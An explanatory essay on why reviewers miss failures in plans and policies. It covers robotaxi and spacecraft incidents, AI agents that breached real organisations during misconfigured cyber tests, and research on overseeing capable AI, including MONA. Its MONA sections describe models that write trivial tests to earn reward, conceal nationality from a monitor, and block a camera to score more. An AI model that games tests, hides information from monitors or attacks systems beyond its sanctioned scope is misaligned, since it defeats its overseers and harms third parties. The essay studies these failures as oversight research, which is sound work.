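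Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a whole region as without power. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes the director as saying that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance." Removing the human check shortens the queue but creates a new branch to review. If a car in a marked region mistakes a working traffic light for a dark one, there may be nobody to correct it.

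### Agents in tests that were not closed

The AI cases began with tests of how well agents could attack computer systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April 2026.

In a closed test, it is reasonable to let an agent attack whatever it can reach, because everything within reach belongs to the exercise. If the test is connected to the outside world, the same permission covers other people's computers. The testers had approved the agents' behaviour for a closed test, but it took place in a connected one. This was a mistake about which branch applied, even if the agents assumed nothing about whether their targets were real.

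The developer may not be the first to notice such a failure. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concerns an attack that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents, which were taking part in an evaluation, had probably carried it out. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a halt to external cyber evaluations and a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training.

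As with the Cruise car, a reviewer could have asked what would happen under the approved behaviour if the belief behind it were false. Testers can check before each run that the environment is closed, and they can also restrict the agent to actions whose consequences would be tolerable if that check were wrong.

### Sorting the causes

The failures had different causes, and more of the same checking would have helped with only some of them.

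| Cause | Example | A check that might have found it |
|---|---|---|
| A modelled branch that nobody reviewed | The Remote Agent's missed signal | Running a model checker on the new code |
| An unmodelled outcome | The missing confirmation on the Remote Agent's second run | Asking the engineers responsible for other systems what could go wrong |
| A response that is sound alone but not in bulk | Waymo's requests for confirmation | Simulating the whole fleet together with its remote workers |
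| A mistaken belief about which branch applies | Cruise's side impact, and the tests that were not closed | Trying each response in situations it was not meant for |

Nayak and colleagues discovered another unmodelled outcome before the flight. Their tests of the planner assumed that the spacecraft needed at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour.

Checking for mistaken beliefs takes more work than checking each branch once. If a plan has ten possible diagnoses, a reviewer must judge ten responses when every diagnosis is assumed correct, but 100 combinations of diagnosis and true situation when any diagnosis can be wrong. The medicine plan needs this check because its workers treat a frozen box as a cold one.

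Checking a response in bulk may be easier than it sounds. If each of 829 cars is either waiting for an answer or not, there are more than 10²⁴⁹ combinations, but the length of the queue depends only on the number of waiting cars, which has 830 possible values. The reviewer would need a more detailed state to find out whether the cars were blocking one another.

Some failures can be described in more than one way, depending on the model. Waymo's dark traffic light was a known situation with a tested response in a model of a single car, but the long queue would be an unmodelled outcome in a model of the fleet that left out the remote workers' limits. An investigator should say which model a description refers to, because the first description might lead a company to retest its cars and the second to expand its model.

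### Why case reports give no failure rate

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions and made 1,593 long stops, but the ratio of stops to crossings, about 23%, does not measure how often cars made long stops at dark junctions. Some stops had nothing to do with traffic lights, one car could stop several times, and a car that waited three minutes before crossing might appear in both totals.

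It would be more useful to know how often the fleet fails in a large power cut, but one such event provides little evidence of that. Even if Waymo had been through ten comparable power cuts and had failed in one, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would run from about 0.3% to 45%. Changes to the system after a failure also make such an estimate out of date.

The Remote Agent deadlocked within about 20 hours of flight, after more than 300 hours of system-level testing without a deadlock. Adding these hours together to get a rate of about one failure in 320 hours would be meaningful only if the conditions were the same throughout. Havelund and colleagues explain that the timing of tasks is very sensitive to the operating environment, so the ground tests may have been poor evidence of how the system would behave in space.

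Investigators also see a biased selection of failures. A serious injury usually leads to an investigation, while a harmless discrepancy like the one on the Remote Agent's second run may go unreported in a less closely watched project. The operator often controls much of the evidence. Waymo's filing mentions two cars that emergency workers had to move, but the company declined to speculate about how its cars had affected the workers. The details about the ambulance and the fires came from the city.

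A single case can still disprove a claim that something cannot happen. It can also show that a supposedly independent safeguard shares a weakness with the system it protects, as the busy hotline did in San Francisco.

### Why the missing branch looks obvious afterwards

Hindsight bias is people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. Case reports encourage this because they follow one path back from the failure. If 1,000 branches looked equally worrying and reviewers had time to examine 50, they had only a 5% chance of examining the one that later failed. The report describes that branch in detail and leaves out the other 999, so the reviewers appear to have missed the only one that mattered.

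After the Remote Agent deadlocked, Havelund and colleagues tested how quickly they could find the mistake on their own. The flight team gave them the code on a Friday but no help finding the mistake. Part of the group picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and the rest built a model of them. By Sunday a model checker had found the deadlock. Once they knew where to look, simplifying the code enough to check it took about two hours, compared with the 12 person-weeks they had spent on the model in 1997.

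Unlike a reviewer before the flight, they knew that the code contained a serious mistake and that it involved communication between two processes. Some also recognised the pattern from their earlier work. Their success shows that the method could find the deadlock, but not that somebody with a limited budget would have applied it to those 700 lines.

The earlier discovery makes the oversight harder to excuse. NASA had known since 1997 that this kind of loop could miss a signal, and searching new code for similar loops would have taken much less work than modelling the whole Executive. Similarly, Waymo knew how many cars and remote workers it had, so it could have estimated the queue in a city-wide power cut without predicting a fire at a particular substation.

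In the Cruise case, a reviewer could have asked what the car would do if its software misclassified a collision. That question did not depend on foreseeing that another driver would knock a pedestrian into the car's path, which would be unreasonable to expect of a reviewer.

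## Arguments about planners more capable than their reviewers

Once NASA's engineers knew that the Remote Agent had a serious error, they found it in a weekend. Reviewers may have more trouble with an AI planner that knows of more possible outcomes than they do, compares far more plans or understands the subject better. Researchers disagree about how much people could still check, and they rely mostly on arguments and small experiments.

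### Putting the plan on paper

Eric Drexler proposes an "open agency" that divides the work of planning and acting, whereas discussions of dangerous AI often imagine a single agent that plans internally and carries out its own plans. In an open agency, several generative models propose competing plans for a goal, and other models criticise and compare the plans to help people choose. Separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule. Independent monitors check the results so that people can revise the plan as work proceeds.

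Drexler argues that the agents carrying out a plan must be able to interpret it, so the planner has to write it down in a form they can use. People may then be able to read it too, and can reject plans that are poorly explained. No single system writes the plan, approves it and acts on it. He concludes that people could get useful work out of AI systems that usually do approximately what their users intend, even if some of them are extremely capable. He is describing projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, not tasks like driving a car, where decisions come too quickly for this kind of review.

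A plan that other programs can follow may still be far too long for a person to check, so the review depends heavily on the programs that act as critics. Suppose each of three critics misses 10% of serious flaws. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only one flaw in 1,000. But if half of each critic's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they will all miss about one in 20. Models trained on similar data could easily share blind spots.

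Revision also weakens the connection between the written plan and what happens. Suppose a reviewer approves the medicine plan, and at checkpoint 4 a monitor reports that the road ahead has closed. If the planner can now replace the rest of the plan, the approved text determines only the first part of the journey. The reviewer really approved a policy, made up of the written plan and whatever process revises it. Checking each revision separately may not be enough, as with the planner that kept flipping an irrelevant switch.

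The written plan can still guarantee something if people limit what a revision may change. They could allow any new route that preserves an invariant, such as always leaving a stop with enough ice to reach the next supply. The proof would then cover revisions that nobody has written yet, as long as the model includes the new roads. Other changes would need new approval, which the driver may not have time to get.

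### Whether checking is easier than planning

Dividing the work doesn't help if the planner has thought of something that none of its critics know about. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a general argument of this kind in *AGI Ruin* (2022):

1. A very capable AI system would be most useful where it knows things about the world that people don't.
2. Without that knowledge, people can't work out all the consequences of its plans.
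3. They therefore can't establish that a plan is safe by inspecting it before it runs.

He was mainly concerned with "pivotal acts", his term for actions drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

The third statement follows from the first two only if safety depends on the consequences that people can't work out. Safety doesn't depend on them in the case of the box of ice, where the invariant holds whichever path the journey takes. The argument is much stronger when the planner's model includes an outcome that the reviewer's model leaves out. A planner whose model included freeze damage could place the vaccine right against the ice, and a reviewer who had never heard of freeze damage would see only that the vaccine stayed cold.

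In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano accepts that AI systems will eventually be far more capable than people, and that people would have very little chance of controlling extremely powerful ones with the wrong goals. But he calls the claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks checking is much easier than generating in virtually every area of research and development. He also expects AI systems to become useful to reviewers for finding problems in proposals before the systems are catastrophically dangerous. Christiano warns that he states most of his disagreements without argument, and he offers no examples for this one.

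In the same year, John Wentworth objected that people get this intuition from problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as those in NP. It can fail for other problems. For example, anybody can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

This example is less of a problem if the reviewer can reject anything unclear. A program with no loops or repeated calls obviously halts, and the reviewer can ask the author of a more complicated one for a proof. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato formalize this advantage in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, where they show that finding sound statements about a program's behaviour is harder than checking those supplied by somebody else. A reviewer of plans can similarly accept only those that come with an invariant.

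Christiano's observation may not carry over from single outputs to policies. A reviewer can easily check a claim that one particular branch fails by following that branch, but a claim that no branch fails covers every branch. Littman and colleagues' theorems suggest that checking such a claim is not always easier than finding a plan, and people in the first capture-the-flag experiment judged such claims correctly less than half the time.

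Research can also succeed when reviewers miss flaws. If a design has ten serious flaws and a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all ten is only 35%. Engineers can usually build a prototype, watch it fail and fix what the reviewer missed. They can't do this with a policy if one of its branches causes irreversible harm.

A reviewer who can judge unfinished work may be more useful. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) studies a checker that can decide whether the beginning of a text can still be extended into one that meets the requirements. Even in very simple settings, this checker can make an intractable writing task tractable. For a plan, the reviewer would judge whether success is still possible after the steps taken so far. The theory assumes that the checker answers correctly, but a reviewer who understands the situation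 less well than the planner may answer incorrectly.

### How selection can hide flaws

If people choose or train planners according to how good their plans look, the remaining flaws may end up on branches that nobody reads. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because only flaws on reviewed branches count against a plan.

Suppose every plan has ten branches, each with an independent 20% chance of a flaw, and the reviewer always reads the same five and catches every flaw in them. An average draft has one flaw among the branches the reviewer reads and one among the others. A program that keeps writing drafts until the reviewer finds nothing wrong will need about three on average. The accepted plan has no flaws on the branches the reviewer reads, so any flaws it has are hidden from the reviewer. It has one hidden flaw on average, the same as a draft chosen at random.

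Training that rewards only what the reviewer sees can add hidden flaws if the planner has limited resources. Suppose the planner has time to correct five branches of its draft. If it chooses them at random, an average of half a flaw remains among the five branches the reviewer sees and half a flaw among the others. If it is trained this way, it will learn to correct the five reviewed branches, and the average number of flaws in the others will double to one.

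But selection can also reduce hidden flaws when the branches of a draft tend to be similar in quality. Suppose half of the drafts are careful, with a 5% chance of a flaw on each branch, and half are careless, with a 35% chance. About 87% of the drafts that pass will be careful, and the average number of hidden flaws will fall from one to about 0.45. This is why inspecting a sample works well in many trades.

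The bias towards unread branches disappears if the reviewer picks the five branches to read at random, after the planner has committed to the plan. A plan with a single flaw then fails the review half the time, wherever the flaw is. The planner must not be able to keep resubmitting the plan, because with ten attempts and a new random choice each time, the flawed plan has a 99.9% chance of passing at least once. A proof that covers every branch also removes the bias, and so does not using the reviewer's verdict to select or train plans. But even if reviewers read every branch, selection will favour plans with flaws they fail to recognise.

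### Judging classes of situations

Reviewers who can't examine every situation can use another program to search for inputs that make a system misbehave. Developers then train the system to behave acceptably on those inputs. In 2018 Christiano discussed this approach, known as adversarial training, as one way to stop AI systems from ever failing catastrophically. He worried that some failures would always be too hard to find. If finding the *N*th failure takes 2^*N* seconds, the 20th takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years.

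Some inputs are impossible to produce in a test. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) uses Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody has published. A system might misbehave only when it sees those factors, which no tester could supply. A tester can still describe such an input as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano proposed having the searcher supply these descriptions, which he called pseudo-inputs. An overseer then uses tools for examining the system's internal workings to judge what the system would do if it received an input that fits the description.

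Hubinger multiplies the probability that a description will apply in real use by the probability that the system would then misbehave. If one input in 10,000 fits a description and the system would misbehave on half of those inputs, training penalises it for a risk of one in 20,000. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting don't count as misbehaviour, so a good result, like an invariant, is little evidence that the system is useful.

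This check could cover some outcomes that nobody has listed, because a description doesn't have to name the hazard. For example, the description "the box is not in the condition that the sensor indicates" applies to a frozen box even if the writer has never heard of freezing. The overseer would still have to work out what the policy does in such cases and recognise that it is harmful.

Hubinger wants the overseer to be a more capable version of the system under review, with people involved at least at first. But a system that has already become deceptive may produce a deceptive overseer. He suggests using an earlier version that people still trust, and having it search the training history for the point where the problem began. With 1,024 saved versions, ten checks are enough to find that point, provided the problem persists once it begins. A system may also behave well only because it hasn't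 yet had the time or information to find a better way to achieve its goal. The overseer would then have to predict conclusions the system has not reached.

Descriptions also don't help much with a system that misbehaves at random. Suppose it has behaved acceptably *m* times in training and will run *n* times in use, under identical conditions. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely at the start, the chance of at least one failure in use is *n*/(*m* + *n* + 1). After a million good training runs, that chance is about 1% for 10,000 uses and 50% for another million.

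Experiments on ordinary adversarial training, which uses real inputs instead of descriptions, had modest results. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) trained a program to filter out text in which somebody gets injured, while people used a special search tool to look for examples it let through. Training on these failures roughly doubled the time people needed to find new ones, so somebody with twice as much time could cancel out the improvement.

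### Approving one action at a time

An overseer's job is easier if it only has to judge the agent's next action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes training AI systems this way. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", meaning that training is short-sighted and the overseer supplies the foresight.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action *a* in state *s* that maximises *r*(*s*, *a*) + *V*(*s*′), where *r* is the immediate reward and *V* is the total reward it can expect from the next state, *s*′, onwards. MONA replaces *V* with an approval score, so the agent maximises *r*(*s*, *a*) + *A*(*s*, *a*). The overseer sets *A* by estimating how useful the action will be later, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those made up of steps whose purpose the overseer understands.

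Some harmful strategies need several steps. An early action may earn no reward itself but allow a later action to earn one. Under MONA, the later reward doesn't count towards the early action, so training gives the agent no reason to take that action, even if the overseer doesn't recognise the strategy. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that branching makes several steps harder to evaluate than a single step of the same length, because the agent can respond to what happens in between.

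An experiment with MONA used a language model that first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received rewards for correct test cases, even if they covered very little of the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

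In another experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on each loan from its own summary. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality, because it had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

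The experiment shows that a model can hide a flaw from a monitor, but not that pressure from the monitor caused the hiding. The monitor was meant to penalise summaries that mentioned nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded these mentions instead, and the model still concealed the information. They think it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

The third test used a simple grid with two boxes, where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, but an agent that blocked the camera with one box could score with both. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. With less accurate approval scores, the MONA agent had to plan a few steps ahead to do the task well, but it could still do so without blocking the camera.

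The approval must not depend on the real outcome. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made after reading each summary, the hidden references to nationality came back. They describe a range of approval methods, from the safest, in which overseers approve only actions that would help them finish the task themselves, to waiting for the final result, which turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the difference between MONA and ordinary training on the grid and added learned approval scores to start exploring this range. The grid is too simple to show how learned approval would work with a planner that understands more than its overseer.

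An agent made safe in this way also won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that a MONA agent would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. In Go this would be a loss with no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is imperfect, a strategy the overseer doesn't understand may be brilliant or harmful, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

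In January 2025, MONA's developers advised against using it for the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited. That assessment may be out of date, because AI agents have since broken into real organisations' computers during tests. However, nobody has shown that MONA would have prevented those incidents.

MONA also can't stop an agent from cheating within a single step, for example by writing code that contains the expected answers, or from persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend keeping each step too small to do unacceptable damage on its own. This can be hard to arrange in a branching plan, because a routine step, such as driving past the last cold room, may be irreversible.

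### Responding to what nobody can describe

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts, which two parties approve before they know what will happen. A contract is incomplete if it doesn't specify what to do in every situation, and the parties may be unable to describe some situations in advance.

In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole concluded that parties who can't describe future events can, under certain conditions, do as well as if they had been able to describe everything. This assumes that the parties can foresee what they might gain or lose, and how likely each possibility is. The contract sets out how they will report what has happened once they both know, with payments that make it worthwhile to be honest.

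For example, a clinic and a carrier might not know what could delay a delivery, but know that dealing with the delay will cost either $100 or $1,000. The contract can set a payment for each cost and let the clinic challenge a false claim, without listing causes such as landslides or strikes. The nuclear procedures that start from symptoms take a similar approach.

The clinic must be able to recognise afterwards what has happened. A carrier that knew about freezing could deliver frozen vaccine to a clinic that didn't, and the clinic wouldn't realise it had anything to challenge. A planner more capable than its reviewer has the same advantage.

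The parties must also foresee the possible losses, which is difficult if they are unaware of what might cause them. In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that the standard way to model uncertainty, a fixed list of possible states, cannot represent this kind of unawareness under some plausible conditions. A simplified version of the difficulty arises in the medicine plan. If the reviewer's list includes freezing, the reviewer has already thought of it, and if it doesn't, nothing on the list represents the omission. The reviewer can add a row for "anything else", but that row doesn't show how likely or harmful the missing outcomes are.

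Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this research to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compare the reward that developers give an AI system to an incomplete contract. In one example, a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in the way. If the reward doesn't mention the vase, the robot has no reason to go round it. A human worker with equally incomplete instructions would avoid it, because law and social norms fill in what the contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need some way to fill these gaps as people do.

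A planner that could do this would have a better fallback than stopping to ask. But people would have to review its policy for filling gaps too, and they couldn't list the situations where it would apply. Courts deal with disputed gaps after the event and can order compensation, but compensation is little use if the harm is irreversible.

Testers could leave a hazard they know about out of a plan and see whether an AI planner warns them about it. For instance, they might give it a vaccine delivery plan that never mentions freezing. A planner that caught many different hazards this way would deserve more confidence than one that didn't, although testers could try this only with hazards they had already thought of.
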